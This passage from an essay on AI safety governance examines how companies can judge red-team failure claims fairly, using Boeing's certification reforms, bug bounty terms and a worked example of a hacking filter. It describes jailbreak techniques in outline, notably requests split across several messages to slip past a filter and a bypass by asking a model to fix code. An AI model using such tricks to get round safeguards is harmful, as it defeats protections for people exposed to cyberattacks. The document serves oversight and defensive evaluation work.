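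Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of the House of Representatives committee that investigated, includes results from a 2016 Boeing survey of its certifying staff. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

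The survey can't show how often pressure changed a finding, and staff who had felt pressure may have been more likely to reply. But the company had these answers from people it employed to make independent judgements about two years before the first crash. The second figure is perhaps the more serious, because a firewall depends on staff reporting breaches that managers can't see or would rather not see.

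Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer selects for the unit, and the manufacturer may not stop them from talking to the agency. A supervisor who interferes with their work faces a civil penalty. Interference includes threats, harassment, and the presence of other duties that conflict with certification. An AI company could apply the same definition to a launch manager who keeps an evaluator busy with other work until the deadline passes.

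The act also set up a panel of experts, which reported in February 2024. Boeing had reorganised the unit's management by then, and the panel concluded that managers had fewer opportunities to interfere with certifying staff or retaliate against them. Some opportunities remained, particularly in decisions about salary and the order of furloughs. The reorganisation may have missed these because managers settle pay and furlough lists for whole departments, long after any one dispute. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture differently.

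The FAA took over the final sign-off on new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and on the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began sharing that work with Boeing, with each signing in alternate weeks. An AI company could similarly give every other week's failure claims to an outside tester. If the tester upheld far more claims than the staff did, the company would have a reason to look further. However, the product team would know whose week it was and might time its launches accordingly.

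Boeing's certifiers have two advantages over an AI company's evaluators. They apply published regulations, and the regulator can revoke the company's authority to certify. Evaluators usually apply criteria that their own employer wrote and can revise. More than a third of the certifiers who answered a survey still felt undue pressure, so a company that relies on a firewall alone should expect its evaluators to feel some too.

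### Can an audit team on the payroll give real assurance?

An internal audit team that reports to the board, not to managers, could check whether the red team and its firewall work. Schuett proposes a written charter that sets out the team's scope and its access to documents, meetings and people. He suggests starting with a head and two full-time auditors, and growing to between three and five auditors over two years. The auditors might, for example, ask an engineer to break a policy and see whether anyone notices. Outsiders would review the audit team every two or three years.

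He acknowledges that there is little evidence. In a survey he cites, 86% of 51 experts agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should have an internal audit team, but the survey measured only opinion. Studies of internal audit come from other industries and mostly concern things like financial performance and fraud. He expects the team to cause friction and cost money, and thinks its value will depend on having auditors who are able and willing to find fault.

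Gomez and colleagues accept that outsiders may see a wholly in-house audit team as "marking one's own homework". An outsourced team looks more independent, but it knows the company less well, needs sensitive material to be shared outside the company, and may belong to a firm that also wants to sell the company advice. Gomez and colleagues prefer an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The choice need not be permanent. The British bank Monzo started with a fully outsourced audit in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

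They also say that the strength of any assurance depends on what the auditors are allowed to see. Auditors who see only policies can judge whether a control looks sensible, but they need interviews and incident records to learn whether people follow it. The 737 MAX is their example. Boeing had written procedures, but audits of actual work found systematic failures to follow them. An auditor who read only a red team's disqualification rule could be wrongly reassured in the same way.

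*Frontier AI Auditing* calls internal audit functions, on their own, "insufficiently independent to provide credible assurance". It argues that the same company that is racing for speed and market position also decides when its own systems are too risky to release, which puts its safety teams under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early. The paper has dozens of authors, and they don't all endorse every claim.

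Part of this disagreement is about who needs the assurance. Schuett has in mind a director who can't tell whether the executives' reports are sound. An auditor who doesn't answer to those executives can help her, even if he owns shares in the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* is concerned with customers, insurers, investors and governments, for whom the board is part of the company under examination. Both sides can be right about this. Schuett calls outside audit a complement to internal audit, and *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that outside audits don't replace internal safety work.

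There is a deeper disagreement over which conflict of interest matters most. If the main danger is a vice-president who plays down a risk, an auditor who can go directly to the board can expose it. If the main danger is that everyone in the company gains from the release, the auditor and the board have the same conflict, and the make-up of the board matters a great deal. At Anthropic, trustees without a financial stake can appoint a majority of the directors, so an auditor with bad news would probably get a fairer hearing there than from a board of investors.

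Independence doesn't make up for poor access, however. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, describes four levels of assurance, of which it considered only the lowest to be achievable at the time. An audit at that level lasts between a few weeks and a few months and relies heavily on what the company provides. The auditor might never learn of a ticket marked "could not reproduce" that an internal auditor could open immediately. Only the two highest levels, which are not yet feasible, aim to detect deliberate deception by the company.

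The evidence from the banks and Boeing supports a middle position. Walls inside the settling banks seem to have reduced bias even though the banks kept the business that caused it, and Boeing's reorganisation left managers fewer ways to interfere. In both cases, though, somebody outside the company could punish a breach, and AI companies so far face much less risk of outside punishment. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage the gravest risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but they can give that job to their own employees.

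## Judging a failure claim and checking that the rules work

Even if Ana has a protected budget, no ties and a manager with no launch to deliver, she can reach a bad decision by testing the wrong version of the filter or stopping too early. The steps below take a claim from report to appeal. Most are ordinary good testing practice, but each also removes a chance for someone with a stake in the result to bias it.

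| Step | What happens | Conflict of interest it limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log | Whoever runs the inbox records the report and saves the current version of the system | A builder's wish to close or quietly repair his own failure |
| 2. Declare ties | Everyone who will handle the claim fills in the disclosure form | Particular ties, such as a marriage or a hoped-for job |
| 3. Fix the test | An untied evaluator writes down the number of attempts and the result that would count as a failure | The temptation to move the bar after seeing results |
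| 4. Reproduce | An untied evaluator makes the attempts on the saved version | A builder's freedom to choose attempts his filter will survive |
| 5. Hide identities | Raters receive the answers without the names of the model, team or reporter | Loyalty to colleagues and rivalry with the reporter |
| 6. Rate twice | Two people rate the answers separately | A tie that one rater never declared |
| 7. Record dissent | Both ratings, with reasons, stay on the ticket | A manager's interest in showing that everyone agreed |
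| 8. Decide | Someone with no launch duties rules on the claim, and the launch owner decides only what to do about it | The launch owner's stake in the date |
| 9. Appeal | The reporter can take a rejection to somebody outside the company | The company-wide interest |

### Logging the claim

Even a fair evaluator has reason to write "could not reproduce" when a report is vague. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI failures and consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers said that to fix a failure they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (through a website or another company's product, for example) and the user's location. Most of the systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

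The FLARE-AI form asks different questions depending on the kind of failure, with six required fields and up to 30 in all. It can also send one report to several developers, databases and coordinating bodies at once, which is a step towards the standard templates and disclosure centres that *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommended. Sharing reports this way may also limit conflicts of interest, since a company can't easily hide a claim that an outside body also holds. Each recipient still judges the claim in its own way, though, and Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether the form speeds up decisions or brings in more reports.

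The company also needs a complete record of the attempts. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people looked for failures in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the software kept every prompt and every answer, so participants couldn't present only the attempts that had worked. A record like this would also stop an evaluator from reporting only the attempts the filter blocked.

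In the invented case of model M, the researcher's log shows that her split messages got through in 4 of 60 attempts. The engineer at the inbox records this nine days before launch and saves a copy of the filter and its settings. After reading the forms, the compliance officer removes five of the eight evaluators and lets the tuner answer questions but not judge. Ana and Ben remain as judges, and the biology red team lends a third, Carla.

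### Fixing the test before seeing results

An evaluator needs a standard to test the claim against. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's defined intent and scope. It proposes that each developer publish a document stating what the whole system is for, how well it should perform and which limits are already known. People expect AI models to make some mistakes, so a single bad answer may prove little. A report has to show that the system does worse than its developer claimed.

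The filter blocks 98% of requests for help with hacking, according to figures M's developer has published, so about 2% get through. Ana needs enough attempts to distinguish a 2% rate from a clearly worse one. If the split messages really work 6.5% of the time, ten attempts would all fail about half the time. With 60 attempts, she could reasonably uphold the claim if four or more succeed, because a filter that lets 2% through would let through that many only about 3% of the time. But 45% of the time, a filter that lets 6.5% through would let through fewer than four. With 200 attempts and a threshold of eight successes, her chances of wrongly upholding the claim and of wrongly rejecting it would each be about 5%.

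The calculation assumes the attempts are independent. Because 200 copies of one request wouldn't be quite independent, Ana spreads the attempts over 20 hacking tasks. She writes down the tasks, the number of attempts and the bar, and the compliance officer dates the note before the first attempt.

A threshold borrowed from elsewhere can give badly wrong results. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems. It covers attacks in which hidden text hijacks a user's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. That threshold is a clear way to decide what to pay for, but it would make Ana reject the split-message trick, even though an attacker who could automatically repeat the trick 50 times would have about a 97% chance of getting through at least once. *Red Teaming AI* (Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli, 2024) mentions the time allowed before an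 attack counts as failed among the choices that need standards set in advance.

The judges at DEF CON changed their criteria twice on the first day. At first they offered $500 bounties for evidence of systematic failure, and then they added $50 for interesting single prompts. When jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) arrived in large numbers, the judges stopped paying $50 for them. Their reasons were sound, and one security engineer who disliked the stricter rule went on to earn a total of $2,350. But the judges came from OLMo's own safety programme, and a product team could tighten its criteria in the same way in the week before a launch. New criteria should therefore apply only to claims that arrive after the change.

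The filter's purpose needs the same protection. The document published for the event could be read as supporting the use of OLMo for legal advice. When one participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice and sometimes made it up, the developer changed the document to rule that use out. The change was fair to users because it warned them, but a developer could easily use such a change to dismiss an awkward claim, so evaluators should apply the document that was in force when the claim arrived. Cattell and colleagues add that a use should come into scope once enough people rely on the model for it, even if the developer never listed it. M's document mentions requests for help with hacking and doesn't limit them to single messages, so the builders can't now argue that requests split across several messages fall outside the filter's purpose.

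### Reproducing the failure and hiding names

Ana should attack the system in the form users will get, with every component connected. While judging reports, the DEF CON panel discovered that when OLMo's filter, WildGuard, spotted a harmful request, it prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse instead of inserting a refusal itself. This setup was more permissive than the panel expected, and someone who tested WildGuard alone would have missed it.

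The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, lists similar surprises in its report on third-party assessments. Repeating a test can expose errors in the original set-up, sensitivity to small changes in wording, and the effect of settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The forum says assessors usually repeat only tests with worrying results, including those close to a threshold. A conflicted evaluator's small choices can affect the outcome most in those cases.

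Ana sends her 200 split requests, and 15 answers get past the filter. She then sends the same 200 requests as single messages, and four answers get past, which matches the published 2%. The filter handles single messages as well as its developer said, but splitting the requests lets more answers through.

She knows too much to rate the answers blind, so she gives them to Ben and Carla. She removes the model's name and the details of the claim, mixes in 21 answers from older models, and shows each rater all 40 answers in random order. Ben and Carla separately mark whether each answer contains help that the filter should have stopped. Of the 15 split-message answers, Ben marks 13 and Carla marks 10. They agree on 12 of the 15, including two that neither marked. Both counts are above eight, so the claim stands whichever rater is right.

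Even with names hidden, Ben may still recognise M's style. The raters also need to see the full request, because whether some answers at DEF CON were harmful depended on why the person had asked. They need the right expertise as well. Carla's is in biology, so when she and Ben disagree about a piece of hacking code, she may simply know less. Competent raters in clinical trials also disagree without being biased. McGregor and colleagues thought the most powerful addition they could make to tests like the one at DEF CON was a tool for labelling answers one by one. With such labels, a third person can review the three disputed answers without repeating the whole exercise.

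### Rating severity when the raters disagree

Ben rates the failure as medium and Carla as high. Each writes down their reasons before seeing the other's. Ben thinks the answers give an attacker little that public hacking tools don't already provide, and Carla thinks they would save an expert several days.

This kind of disagreement took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. The US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone and restored them on 1 July. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, the alarm followed Amazon's discovery that it could get past Fable's safeguards by asking the model to fix code. Weaker models could find the same security holes. Techzine agreed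 with Anthropic that the bypass was minor, but admitted that it knew very few of the details.

Shortly afterwards Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. It scores a jailbreak on four things, and the sum gives a level from 0 to 4:

1. how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
2. how many different tasks it works on;
3. how easily someone can turn it into a working attack;
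4. how easily attackers could discover it.

Judges can raise the calculated severity level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. This helps protect against a nervous launch owner, who could otherwise ask them to lower a severe rating "in context".

Most of the remaining discretion is in the first score. A zero there ends the scoring, and the jailbreak counts as informational. Ben could give a zero in good faith, but a tied evaluator could also give one to make the problem go away. Anthropic also had an interest in the definition, because a scale that gives no weight to help available elsewhere supports the view of the Fable bypass that Anthropic had just been defending. The definition may still be right. A company that adopts it could require both raters to agree on a zero and to name the tool that already does the same job.

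In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks across companies. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that it has four scores from zero to three, and that the gain over existing tools again limits the total. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. At least no single company's product team could rewrite a shared scale, but the forum's founders would all gain from lenient ratings.

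When two ratings differ, M's developer acts on the higher one until a specialist settles the difference, rather than averaging them, because a missed failure in a hacking filter does more harm than a short delay. The head of the red team, who has no launch duties, upholds the claim and its high rating and attaches Ben's dissent. The vice-president, who can't change this finding, decides to launch M on time without its programming agent, the feature that would make it easiest for an attacker to automate split messages. The product team changes the filter to read whole conversations, Ben repeats the test with fresh requests, and 3 of 200 get through. The company then releases the agent.

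### How bug bounties settle disputes

If only six answers had got through, Ana would have rejected the claim, and the researcher might have wanted someone else to review it. AI companies already face this situation, mainly in bug bounties, where the terms leave the decision to the company.

Under its May 2026 security bounty policy, Anthropic decides at its "sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists. It asks for reproducible steps and excludes jailbreaks, which belong to a different scheme. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many requests. Participants receive a fixed set of harmful biology questions, and Anthropic grades the answers with an internal rubric.

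OpenAI's biology bounty has a clearer test. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for one prompt that would get answers to all five of its questions in a fresh chat without setting off moderation. Participants can mostly tell for themselves whether they have succeeded. When OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent in July, it raised the reward to $50,000 and kept rewards for partial successes at its discretion. People are more likely to disagree about partial successes than clear ones. Neither company's published terms include a rule on which employees may judge.

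Both biology programmes also require a confidentiality agreement. Cattell and colleagues point out that when a software company rejects a researcher's report, the researcher can still publish it and seek support. Participants in these programmes can't do that without permission. The secrecy is reasonable, since a working method might help somebody make a weapon, but it leaves participants dependent on the company's judgement of its own safeguards.

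Cattell and colleagues propose letting reporters appeal any rejection to an independent panel, which could examine the company's confidential data, request more, and settle the matter without a public fight. They expect most reports never to reach the panel. They had planned a panel of independent experts for the DEF CON event, but according to McGregor and colleagues, the developer's staff and their partners at the UL Research Institutes ruled on the reports. Volunteer ombudspeople helped participants argue their case. Ombudspeople can help reporters who don't know the company's procedures, but they can't overrule the company.

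Bounty platforms, which sit between companies and researchers, come closer to an independent appeal. Intigriti's *Mediation and compensation process* gives a disputed report to a mediator from outside the team that first assessed it. It disqualifies anyone with a conflict of interest, such as a former employee of the company or an acquaintance of the person who asked for mediation. This is the kind of automatic rule proposed earlier for evaluators, and it covers ties to both sides. The mediator has up to 30 days. The company still makes the final decision on severity, but if Intigriti sides with the researcher and the company won't pay, the platform itself pays her up to €1,000. It may also suspend a company that loses more than five such cases in a year.

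That is a large exception, because severity is one of the most common subjects of dispute, along with payment and scope, according to TechTarget. HackerOne, the platform that hosts Anthropic's programmes, also has a separate mediation team with technical training. The team asks the company for context and recommends a change where the researcher has a point, according to HackerOne's *Navigating Hacker Mediations*. HackerOne tells researchers that the team won't take a report that has been closed for more than three months.

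M's developer could improve on this by signing up an outside tester for appeals. The tester would run the dated test on the saved version, and the company would have to accept the resulting count, though it would still decide what to do about the launch. If the company rejected the researcher's claim, it would send her the number of attempts, the bar and the count, so she could judge whether an appeal is worth making.

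### Planted claims and warning signs

A company can follow all these steps on paper while its evaluators still reject valid claims, so it has to look for wrong decisions.

*Planted claims* are test reports whose correct verdict is already known. Internal audit could take a real failure from last year, save the version of the filter that had it, and have someone outside the company report it through the normal inbox. Some planted claims must be false, or an evaluator who upheld every claim would score perfectly. Staff should know that planted claims exist, and the auditor should reveal each one before it delays a launch.

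A few planted claims can expose gross carelessness. A team that normally misses one valid claim in ten would miss five or more out of ten planted ones only about once in 600 tests. Smaller differences take far more planted claims to detect, and a company would need about 80 valid ones per group to distinguish judges who miss 20% from judges who miss 40%. Planted claims are also better at detecting carelessness than favoritism, because an evaluator who would protect a friend's new filter has no such motive when the auditor sends him an old one.

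Counting recusals takes less work. Five of the eight evaluators have a listed tie to M's filter, so if the company assigns 40 claims about it at random, it should have to replace the first evaluator about 25 times. If the log shows only four replacements, people may be failing to declare their ties. It may also be that the inbox engineer has learned not to assign these claims to evaluators with ties, which is harmless, and the auditor can ask her whether she has.

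Severity ratings that fall before launches are a more direct sign of pressure. Suppose evaluators rate 30% of upheld claims as severe in ordinary weeks, but only 6 of 40 in the two weeks before launches. Chance alone would produce six or fewer about one time in 40. But ratings can also fall because the product team fixed the worst failures first, or because newer tools make the same failure less serious. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner now detects the vulnerability. A company can separate these explanations by having someone rate the same claims again with the dates removed, against the tools that existed when each claim arrived.

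### Judging old rejections again

Rejected claims need the most attention because a wrong rejection leaves little trace. The software company GitLab's *HackerOne Process* tells staff to reopen a report if a later one shows that they mishandled it, and to pay the second reporter for bringing it back to their attention. This is a good practice, but it works only if somebody reports the same problem again. Outsiders can rarely help, because under the default setting in HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a report becomes public after 30 days without objection only if the company has marked it as resolved.

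A company can instead have outsiders rejudge a sample of the claims it rejected. The outsiders shouldn't know who rejected a claim, or even that it was rejected, so the company should mix in some claims it upheld. The outsiders also need the version of the filter that was running at the time, which is one more reason to save it.

Suppose the outsiders uphold 18 of 120 claims that tied evaluators had rejected, and 7 of 120 that untied evaluators had rejected. That is 15% against 5.8%, a gap of about 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 17. If the two groups were really alike, a gap this large in either direction would appear about one time in 50, so chance is a poor explanation. The size of the gap is less certain. Ties could account for anywhere from about two wrong rejections in every 120, which would hardly justify a rule, to about 20.

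Evaluators without ties made seven of the 18 mistakes, so disqualifying and replacing every evaluator with ties would have prevented perhaps 11.

The comparison doesn't show that ties caused the gap, because the company didn't assign claims at random. Builders tend to receive the claims that nobody else understands. If someone sorts the 240 claims by difficulty, the result might look like this:

| | Rejected by tied evaluators | Of these, upheld by outsiders | Rejected by untied evaluators | Of these, upheld by outsiders |
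|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard claims | 90 | 18 | 35 | 7 |
| Easy claims | 30 | 0 | 85 | 0 |
| All | 120 | 18 | 120 | 7 |

Both groups were wrong on one in five of the hard claims and none of the easy ones, so the whole gap in their error rates comes from the tied evaluators judging a larger share of hard claims. The mix of claims could also hide a bias, if the tied evaluators had received mostly easy claims but made more mistakes than the other group on claims of the same difficulty.

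The number of valid claims each group received also matters. Suppose the tied evaluators upheld 54 claims, all valid, and wrongly rejected 18, while the untied evaluators upheld 21, all valid, and wrongly rejected 7. Both groups then missed 25% of the valid claims they received (18 of 72 and 7 of 28). But if the tied evaluators had upheld only 21, they would have missed 46% (18 of 39). The ticket log contains the numbers upheld, so the auditor should always report them with the reversals.

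Sorting claims by difficulty helps only if the person sorting them doesn't know the outcomes, and even then, differences that nobody thought of will remain. A better method is to have a tied and an untied evaluator separately judge the same old claims, with an outsider supplying the reference answers, so that difficulty is identical for both. The company can do this without breaking its own disqualification rule because the tied evaluator's judgement won't affect any decision. But he will know that, and may be fairer than he would be shortly before a launch.

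A working disqualification rule should also leave few recent rejections by tied evaluators to examine. The 120 rejections would have to come from the year before the rule began, from waivers, or from ties such as tuning that the company left to case-by-case judgement. Checking old tickets is therefore most useful while a company is still deciding which ties to put on its list.

Whatever caused the gap, the outsiders have identified 25 reports that the company probably should have upheld. The company should reopen all of them, including the seven rejected by evaluators without ties, check whether the failures still occur in the current version, and tell the people who filed the reports.
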